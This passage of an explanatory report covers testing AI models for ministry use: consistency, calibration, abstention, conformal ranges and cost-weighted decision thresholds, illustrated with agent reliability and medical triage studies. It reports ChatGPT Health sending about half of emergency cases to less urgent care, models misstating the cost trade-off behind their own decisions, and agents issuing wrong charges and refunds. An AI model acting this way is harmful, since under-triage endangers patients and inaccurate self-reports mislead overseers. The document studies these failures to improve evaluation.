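If a drop remains after these checks, the tester next needs to find out which problems cause it. Suppose the ministry sorts its lost problems and notices that most of them have a figure hidden in a footnote. This pattern is a good lead, but searching through enough categories will usually turn up something by chance. If a tester checks 20 kinds of alteration that have no effect, and uses a 5% limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

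The remedy is to write new problems that target the suspected weakness and test the model again. Suppose the ministry prepares 50 new pairs of problems from 50 different files, with the figure in the main text in one version and in a footnote in the other. If the model fails 12 pairs only in the footnote version and 2 only in the main-text version, its score drops by 20 points when the figure is in a footnote. If the placement made no difference, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be 1.3%. The interval for the drop is wide, from about 6 to 34 points, but the ministry can still act on the result by having someone move figures out of footnotes before a file goes to the model.

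Small drops are much harder to confirm. If 16% of outcomes change, as they did in the original test, a tester needs nearly 1,400 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points. Few ministries have that many closed files. With 200 pairs, a tester who finds no clear drop may still have missed a drop of several points, so the report should give the interval instead of stating that rewording has no effect.

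## Checking whether the model is consistent and knows when it may be wrong

After all this testing, a ministry may know that its model gets 80% of unfamiliar files right. But that figure is an average over many files, so an official can't tell from it whether a particular answer is right.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how consistent a model is. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on every file. If five officials separately ask it the same question about one file, the chance that all five get the right answer is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that always succeeds on the same 80 files out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 is also 80% accurate, but all five officials would get the right answer on 80% of the files.

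### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) measures such differences in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields like aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Metrics | Trend from early 2024 to mid-2026 |
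|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent do the same thing when the task is the same? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Little improvement |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most models cope well with failures and formats, but results on rewording vary widely |
| Predictability: does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Better calibration, mixed discrimination |
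| Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance, severity of harm | Fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

A Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing, reading files or running code and have short factual answers. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's simulated customers and changes their bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

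For outcome consistency, let p_t be the share of runs in which the agent solved task t, and T the number of tasks. Then

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)².

If a model solves a task in four of five runs, its consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. With only five runs, the metric overstates the consistency of erratic models. A model that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average.

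Outcome consistency was low for all the models. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study that covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a range of 30% to 75%. According to the final version, readers spotted a mistake in the earlier calculation of this metric, so the range may not be exact. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

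The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because a rare disaster could go unnoticed in an average. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would not be a separate concern for a model that is always right, but they argue that current models are far from that point. In the blog post, they estimate that unsupervised work in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. They concede that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring full reliability within three years, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

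The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It used only one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. The temperature was set to zero for models that allowed it, so consistency may be lower in ordinary use.

### Do agent tasks stand in for advice?

An official who asks for advice on the insulation scheme wants a judgement with reasons, which neither benchmark tests. GAIA checks only whether a short answer matches the key, and τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the right state. GAIA is closer to policy analysis, since the agent must find facts in several sources and combine them. Reliability also improved least on GAIA, which is a reason for caution, but the benchmark scores do not apply to work on a ministry's files.

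A person also sees advice before anyone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a less reliable system can therefore be useful, because the person can correct or reject its output. This works only if the person can see the error. A refund of 5,000 euros on a 50-euro ticket is obviously wrong, but a wrong figure from an annex may not be obvious in a fluent memo.

The methods apply to other settings better than the numerical results do. A ministry can give its model the same file five times and compare the recommendations, but it must first decide what counts as the same recommendation. Two memos may both favour extending a scheme, one because it saves energy and the other because it creates jobs. They count as the same if the minister needs only a yes or no, but not if the minister will use the reasons in a speech to parliament.

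### Measuring whether confidence means anything

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, a tester sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence. Group b has n_b answers, an average confidence of c_b and an accuracy of a_b. The expected calibration error is

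ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b|.

The Brier score compares confidence with the outcome of each answer. Write c_i for the confidence in answer i, and y_i for its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Brier loss = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract them from 1, so that higher is better.)

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. Ties are common because models often state their confidence in round numbers, but the formula printed in the Princeton study gives no credit for them. A tester who copies it literally would give a model that always states the same confidence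 a score of 0 rather than 0.5.

Consider a model that states 90% confidence on every answer. It is right on 90% of familiar cases and 70% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier loss | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the familiar cases the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the unfamiliar cases it is also overconfident. Its Brier loss there is 0.25, the same as if it had stated 50% confidence in every answer. A test that mixes the two kinds of case can hide this. If one case in five is unfamiliar, the model is right 86% of the time and its overall calibration error is only 0.04.

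When a model always states the same confidence c and has accuracy a, the Brier loss splits into two parts:

Brier loss = a × (1 − a) + (c − a)².

The first part rises from 0.09 to 0.21 because the model is wrong more often, and the second rises from 0 to 0.04 because it is overconfident. Three quarters of the increase therefore comes from lower accuracy rather than poor calibration. The Princeton study uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability, so a model can improve on that measure by becoming more accurate, without getting better at recognising its errors. Since accuracy rose over the period, this would tend to make the gain in reliability look larger than it was.

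Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. Overconfidence was severe on τ-bench, though it improved modestly in newer Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect results no better than chance. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse.

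Faulty answer keys can make a model look overconfident, because its confident, correct answers are marked wrong. When the researchers removed the flawed τ-bench tasks, calibration was among the measures that improved most. A tester should fix the answer key before judging the model's confidence.

### Calibration of reasoning models under shift

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to report doubt. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found severe overconfidence in models trained this way and in ordinary models trained to follow instructions. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that, for a model rewarded only for right answers, the average Brier loss rose from 0.41 on familiar benchmarks to 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, and the average calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.50. A model would get almost exactly these figures if it stated 100% confidence in every answer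 and was right 60% of the time on the familiar benchmarks and 50% on the unfamiliar ones. If the tested model did this, its confidence did not fall when the problems became unfamiliar.

Training can also target confidence directly. With an existing method of this kind, the Brier loss rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, and the calibration error fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20. The new method in *RL-ARC* did a little better, with a calibration error of 0.16 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which means stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average.

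How well calibration training carries over depends on the new task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration improved on the hard science questions in GPQA and the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, differed more from the training data, and its results had to be interpreted separately. Overall, calibration on unfamiliar material remained difficult.

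Even after this kind of training, models may also state only a few different confidence values, such as 90% and 95%, so many answers tie and are hard to rank. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning to address this. For one training method, the added stage raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy across tasks from 0.62 to 0.98 in mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning.

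Each of these works reports good results for a method it proposes, so independent replications would be useful. A ministry that rents a commercial model can't retrain it in any case, but during its own tests it can ask for a confidence rating with every answer and calculate the three measures separately for routine and unfamiliar files.

### Asking again, and asking differently

Rabanser and colleagues relied on models' stated confidence because commercial services rarely reveal internal probabilities. They call it the only method available to ordinary users, but anyone can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

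Checking whether repeated answers agree works well when the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model always gets 70 files out of 100 right, always gives the same wrong answer on 10, and is right half the time on the other 20, with different wrong answers each time. A single answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. If staff ask five times about each file and accept only unanimous answers, they will accept about 80 files, and 10 of those will be wrong. The error rate falls to about 12%, but asking 500 times would not reduce it further, because the model gives the same wrong answer on those 10 files every time.

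At a temperature of zero, a model may give the same answer five times simply because that setting removes almost all the randomness. If the answers never vary, the tester should try a slightly higher temperature.

Agreement can give better-calibrated confidence estimates than a model's internal probabilities when the test problems differ from those used for calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this by changing the language of the problems. An agreement-based method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own text. However, a version that used those probabilities to estimate agreement was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

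Rewording a question can catch errors that repeating it misses. If the answer changes when a figure moves from a footnote to the main text, at least one of the answers is wrong. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounts for much of the variation in scores, which is a reason to test different wordings.

The Princeton study measures robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. The paired table of gains and losses shows all twenty changes.

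### A second model, and errors that everyone makes

Another option is to ask a second model for its own answer. If two models are each wrong on 20 files out of 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4. If similar training data has led them to make similar mistakes, both could be wrong on as many as 20. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, for instance, gave the same wrong answer to the kiwi problem.

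The second model can instead judge the first one's answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) also tested this, and the judges' ratings clustered around 0.5, so they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal state, did better on familiar tasks, but their gains did not consistently carry over to unfamiliar coding tasks and factual questions. The paper promotes a rival method, which may have affected how much effort went into tuning these alternatives.

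A model's answer can be wrong even when all of these signs suggest it is right. When the insulation scheme's running costs are 10% of the grants, the correct answer is 1,212 houses. A model that answers 1,200 may be very confident, repeat that answer five times and give it again when the question is reworded. A second model may make the same mistake.

Checking the answer against the conditions of the problem works better than collecting more opinions. At 4,950 euros per house, 1,200 houses cost 5.94 million euros. That leaves 60,000 euros of the 6 million unspent, enough for another 12 houses. Many policy recommendations contain totals, dates or legal conditions that can be checked in the same way, though few can be checked as fully as this one.

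### Predicting failure from what a task demands

Evaluators can also estimate the risk of error before the model answers. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as the amount of material. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

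The same scales can describe a model's abilities. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should solve about half the questions at level 4 of that scale. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question demands between 0 and 2 on these scales, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so an organisation that knew only the first score would have expected a much higher second score.

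The researchers trained a simple statistical model on each language model's past results to predict individual failures from the demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Averaged over 15 language models, its AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. Its calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.04. A fine-tuned Llama model that read the questions directly matched it on familiar tasks (0.84) and did slightly worse on new ones (0.79). Predicting from average accuracy alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same prediction.

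These results are encouraging, but reasoning models were harder to predict. In the preprint of the same work (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), AUROC on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and the collection has few questions hard enough to challenge newer models. The ratings also depend on the text of the question, so they can't reflect an unwritten promise to a coalition partner.

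A ministry could use the scales more modestly, by rating both its own files and a benchmark's questions and comparing the ratings. If the files require much more of some ability than the questions do, a high score on that benchmark gives little reassurance that the model can handle the files.

### Letting the model abstain

Once a ministry has some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, it can send those files to a person. Coverage is the share of files on which the ministry accepts the model's answer. Suppose a model answers 100 unfamiliar files, gets 70 right and gives each answer one of three levels of confidence.

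| Confidence | Answers | Right | Coverage if this level and those above are accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 46 | 50% | 8% |
| Medium | 30 | 18 | 80% | 20% |
| Low | 20 | 6 | 100% | 30% |

Accepting only the high-confidence answers reduces the errors from 30 to 4. People must then handle the other 50 files, including 24 that the model got right. The AUROC here is about 0.80. If it were 0.5, the error rate among accepted answers would stay at about 30% however many files the ministry held back. Where the ministry should set the confidence threshold depends on how serious each of the two kinds of error is, which the next section covers.

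A rule for accepting answers that was chosen on familiar files may fail on unfamiliar ones. If a ministry accepts any answer with at least 85% confidence, it will accept every answer from the model that states 90% confidence on everything, including the 30 in every hundred that are wrong on unfamiliar files. The rule therefore needs testing on unfamiliar files too. The error rate should be reported together with coverage, the share of files on which the model's answer is accepted, because a rule that keeps the error rate at 8% by accepting only one file in twenty saves little work.

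Rabanser and colleagues measured how their agents' accuracy changed when low-confidence answers were left out. On GAIA, most models became somewhat more accurate, with the clearest gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, leaving out low-confidence answers was no better than leaving out answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. With 26 tasks, the τ-bench test could easily miss a small effect. Still, the same model can abstain usefully on one kind of work and not on another, so a ministry can't infer from someone else's test that a model will do so on the ministry's own files.

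### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around a new answer, with a guaranteed chance that the range contains the truth. Suppose a model has forecast the number of applications for 99 closed schemes. For each scheme, a tester calculates the error as a percentage of the forecast, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error is 25%, so the range for a new scheme with a forecast of 1,200 applications is 900 to 1,500.

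This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true number if the old and new schemes are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 90, and so is no larger than 25%, is 90%. In general, with n past cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the tester uses the error in place

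k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its ranges will be wide. It applies only on average across all cases. If one scheme in seven is unfamiliar, an overall rate of 90% could combine 95% for routine schemes with 60% for unfamiliar ones.

A shift breaks exchangeability and with it the guarantee, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* acknowledges for its own method. If energy prices double, applications may far exceed anything in the old records, and the new error no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the ranking. A weaker statement survives. Let d be the most by which the shift changes the probability of any set of error sizes. Then

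chance that the range contains the truth ≥ 1 − α − d.

With α = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the guaranteed rate falls from 90% to 70%. But nobody can measure d without outcomes from the new conditions.

If only the mix of cases has changed, testers can give more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right. Reweighting doesn't help if the relation between file and outcome has changed, because the old outcomes no longer describe the new cases. For a one-off decision such as closing a border during an epidemic, testers must first find past cases that are exchangeable with it. A 90% range built from a hundred seasonal flu outbreaks has no such guarantee for a new virus.

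## Turning a probability into a recommendation when errors have unequal costs

Suppose a health ministry's model puts the chance that an outbreak has begun at 12%, and past results suggest that its estimates are sound. A recommendation on whether to raise the alarm depends both on that estimate and on a judgment of how much worse it would be to miss an outbreak than to raise a false alarm, and more evidence about whether an outbreak has begun can't settle that judgment.

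### The decision threshold

The cost ratio r is the cost of missing a case that needed action, divided by the cost of acting on one that did not. Suppose an outbreak response costs 1 million euros whether or not there is an outbreak, and an outbreak without a response costs 11 million. A false alarm then wastes 1 million, and a missed outbreak costs 10 million more than responding would have, so r is 10.

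Count a false alarm as 1 unit of cost and a missed case as r units. If p is the probability that the case needs action, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p and holding back has an expected cost of p × r. Acting is cheaper when

p × r > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + r).

The decision threshold is 1/(1 + r), which is 50% when both errors are equally bad, 16.7% when r is 5, and 9.1% when r is 10. With an estimate of 12%, the ministry should raise the alarm if r is 10 but not if it is 5. Two officials who accept the same estimate can therefore reasonably make opposite recommendations if they weigh the errors differently.

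Staff can use similar arithmetic to decide which of a model's answers to review. If a wrong answer costs w times as much as a review, and the reviewer always finds the right answer, accepting an answer costs less on average when its chance of being wrong is below 1/w. In the earlier example of 100 unfamiliar files, the answers with high, medium and low confidence were wrong 8%, 40% and 70% of the time. If a wrong answer costs twice as much as a review, the limit is 50%, so staff should accept the high- and medium-confidence answers. If it costs five times as much, the limit is 20%, and they should accept only the high-confidence answers. If it costs twenty times as much, the limit is 5%, and they should review everything.

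Average accuracy does not reflect how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested 20 models on questions where errors varied in seriousness, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in the value of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered more readily than Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which helped it where errors were minor and hurt it where they were serious.

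### The ChatGPT Health study

The most detailed evidence on errors with unequal consequences comes from medical triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's public service ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote each of 30 scenarios once with only symptoms and history, and once with added measurements such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

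In 64 of the 960 answers, the study's physicians considered the emergency department the only right choice. ChatGPT Health recommended it in 31 of these and told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33 (52%). Its explanations often mentioned the danger signs. In an asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. When the physicians would have accepted either of the two most urgent levels, it recommended the less urgent one 73% of the time.

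The 52% comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 asthma emergencies, but only 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed none in 128 other answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. In the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that the 16 variants hardly changed the results, so the service had not really faced 960 separate tests. The formula for problems made from one template also applies here. If answers within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 64 answers would carry about as much information as four independent ones.

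The answer key for the asthma cases is also disputed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report that a physician who examined some of the cases did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Without the asthma cases, the miss rate falls to 16%. The three physicians who wrote the key agreed closely with one another, so one more opinion does not overturn it. But the dispute shows that whether a patient "needs emergency care" depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, so the key already contains a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

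The wording of the prompt and the required answer format can also change how often models miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the miss rate was 17% with the original prompt, which required a letter. When the descriptions read like a patient's own message, the miss rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a letter. Every miss in the free answers advised seeing a doctor the same day, which counted as the second most urgent level. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now and go to the emergency department if either was high. Scoring that answer as a single letter leaves out the condition.

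The effect doesn't always go in that direction. In a separate asthma test by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. A ministry that wants a yes or no from its model should test it with a yes-or-no question, and read some free answers to see which conditions the short answer leaves out.

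### Poor recognition or the wrong threshold?

A model can miss an emergency because it judges the patient to be safe, or because it recognises the danger but sets too high a threshold for acting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the triage cases to separate these explanations. It excluded 384 cases in which the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department, leaving 576, of which 64 were emergencies. In the remaining cases, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* supports the 10% figure, since its tables imply 50 or 51 false alarms among 512 patients.

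Yamin and colleagues then tested six models, each at three reasoning settings. One was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a yes-or-no decision. The probabilities ranked the cases very well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure.

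*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated the cost ratio r behind a model's decisions by finding the probability threshold that best fitted them. A model that refers patients from a probability of 20% upwards behaves as if r were (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. With no instructions about costs, the models leaned towards safety by amounts that varied with the model and its reasoning setting. Anyone who deploys a model without stating costs therefore accepts a value judgment they did not choose. Asking the model about it may not help, because the paper found that models often misstate the ratio their decisions reflect.

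Yamin and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. An implicit threshold also doesn't explain the whole gap. At the same rate of false alarms, using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. One possible reason is that ChatGPT Health did not apply a single consistent threshold.

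The plain GPT-5-mini also leaned towards safety, so the service's tendency not to refer may have come from its instructions or the four-letter question rather than the underlying model. The high AUROC was calculated from 18 scenarios, excluding borderline ones. In a larger set that counted borderline cases as emergencies, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 for the four models shown at high reasoning.

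Models can still differ in how well they tell cases apart. A lower threshold reduces misses but never false alarms, so a model that makes fewer errors of both kinds must be better at this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* may offer an example. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11. Across all 150 answers, ChatGPT-5.5 also overestimated the urgency slightly less often, 8 times against 11, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

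### Telling a model what errors cost

If the threshold is part of the problem, telling the model the cost of each error should help. Yamin and colleagues gave models these costs, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. When a missed emergency cost 5 or 10 times as much as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, without making more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would normally add some unnecessary referrals, so this gain is also consistent with the caveat that ChatGPT Health was making poor use of the model's probabilities.

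The models differed in how closely they followed the stated cost ratios. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini did so when they could reason, but barely changed their decisions when they couldn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the instructions required, especially at extreme ratios. Stating the threshold itself, such as 9%, gave similar results to stating the costs.

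Small models can fail to turn a probability into a consistent recommendation even when the arithmetic is simple. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets, including finance, education and marketing. In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should recommend support when the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Three of the six cut this to between 5% and 8% by reasoning first.

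The stated probabilities also moved when the prompt mentioned costs. For direct answers, the shift was typically 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. The chance that a student will drop out does not depend on the price of support, so this shift is an error. A ministry can avoid it by asking for the probability in a conversation that doesn't mention costs, then applying the threshold in a spreadsheet. This also leaves a record of which part of the recommendation came from the model and which from the ministry.

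The threshold in the spreadsheet has to suit the model, because most of the models in the triage reanalysis were poorly calibrated. If a model estimates 40% for patients of whom only 17% need emergency care, applying a threshold of 16.7% to its estimates will send too many people there. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a modest number of local cases that experts have reviewed. For each possible threshold, the tester counts the misses and false alarms, multiplies the misses by r, and adds the false alarms. The tester then picks the threshold with the lowest total, which might be about 40% in this example. The method works as long as the model ranks cases well and the relation between its estimates and the outcomes stays the same.

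### Two policies for the same patients

A policy that makes more errors can have a lower total cost. In the 576 triage cases, one illustrative policy misses 33 emergencies and raises 51 false alarms, much like ChatGPT Health. A second misses 4 and raises 143. The second policy combines the lowest catch rate and the highest false-alarm rate among the other three models highlighted in the reanalysis, so it does not describe any one of them.

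| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 33 | 4 |
| False alarms | 51 | 143 |
| Accuracy | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Total cost if r = 1 | 84 | 147 |
| Total cost if r = 5 | 216 | 163 |
| Total cost if r = 10 | 381 | 183 |

The two policies do equal harm when 33r + 51 = 4r + 143, which gives r = 92/29, or about 3.2. Above that ratio, the second policy does less harm even though it is right about 11 percentage points less often. The two parties can choose between these policies without agreeing on an exact ratio. If one thinks a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit and the other thinks it is 50 times as bad, both should prefer the second policy.

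Sending everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies but cause 512 unnecessary visits. That is better than the second policy only if a missed emergency is more than about 92 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

### When emergencies are rarer than in the test

Emergencies made up 64 of the 576 cases (11.1%) because of how the researchers designed and selected the cases. Among people who use a health service at home, the share may be much lower, say 2%. An estimated probability of an emergency that was right for the test would then be too high for these users.

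The correction for label shift is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an emergency, and that estimate assumes 11.1% of cases are emergencies.

1. The estimate has odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
2. The odds of an emergency in the test are 64/512 = 0.125. Dividing 0.429 by 0.125 gives 3.43, which is how strongly this patient's file points to an emergency.
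3. In the new setting, the odds before anyone reads the file are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 3.43 gives 0.070.
4. Converting back to a probability gives 0.070/1.070, or about 6.5%.

At a cost ratio of 5, the threshold is 16.7%, so the patient should go to the emergency department if the 30% estimate is right but not if the 6.5% estimate is. At 6.5%, the ratio would have to be above about 14 to justify the visit.

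The choice between the two policies also changes. If they keep the same error rates among 10,000 people with 200 emergencies, the first misses about 103 and raises 976 false alarms, while the second misses about 13 and raises 2,737. The second is now better only if r exceeds about 19, instead of 3.2. That threshold is also correct only if every unnecessary visit does the same harm. Nearly 2,000 extra visitors could delay care for people who are seriously ill, so later visits may do much more harm than earlier ones.

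The correction assumes that, among people who have an emergency, any given description is as common in the new setting as it was in the test, and that the same is true among people who do not. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* gave a reason to doubt this: people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult ChatGPT Health. If those with the most obvious symptoms call an ambulance, the emergencies that reach the service will look milder than those in the test. A mild description would then be a stronger sign of an emergency than it was in the test, and the corrected figure could be too low.

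The model's 30% estimate must also reflect the share of emergencies in the test, which was 11.1%. The prompt didn't include this share, so the tester can't assume the estimate reflects it. The tester has to check whether about 30% of the test cases given a 30% estimate were emergencies, and recalibrate the estimates if they were not.

### From triage to policy and business

The method transfers best to decisions that an organisation makes many times, that have two options, and whose outcomes it can later check. Examples are a university offering support to students at risk of dropping out and a bank looking for fraudulent payments. Both can review past cases, choose a threshold and recalculate it when the share of cases needing action changes.

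Many policy choices have more than two options and outcomes. The rule then becomes to choose the action a with the lowest expected cost,

expected cost of a = Σ P(j) × C(a, j), summed over the possible outcomes j,

where C(a, j) is the cost of taking action a when j happens. The invented figures below are for a government facing a possible epidemic abroad.

| Action | No epidemic (70%) | Mild (20%) | Severe (10%) | Expected cost |
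|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the border open | 0 | 20 | 200 | 24 |
| Screen travellers | 5 | 10 | 120 | 17.5 |
| Close the border | 40 | 42 | 60 | 42.4 |

A model asked only whether to close the border would correctly answer "no" but would not mention screening, the option with the lowest cost here. The table also needs nine costs instead of one ratio, and any of them can be wrong. Tests of yes-or-no decisions do not show whether a model can propose the right options or estimate the costs for such a table.

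People may also disagree about the costs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent can reasonably want different trade-offs in triage. In government, the decision may be mainly about this disagreement. If a finance minister puts the cost ratio at 3 and a health minister puts it at 20, their thresholds for acting are 25% and 4.8%. Both would act at an estimate of 40%, and neither would at 2%. At 12%, only the health minister would act, so any recommendation takes one minister's side. The model should therefore give the probability and show which action each ratio supports.

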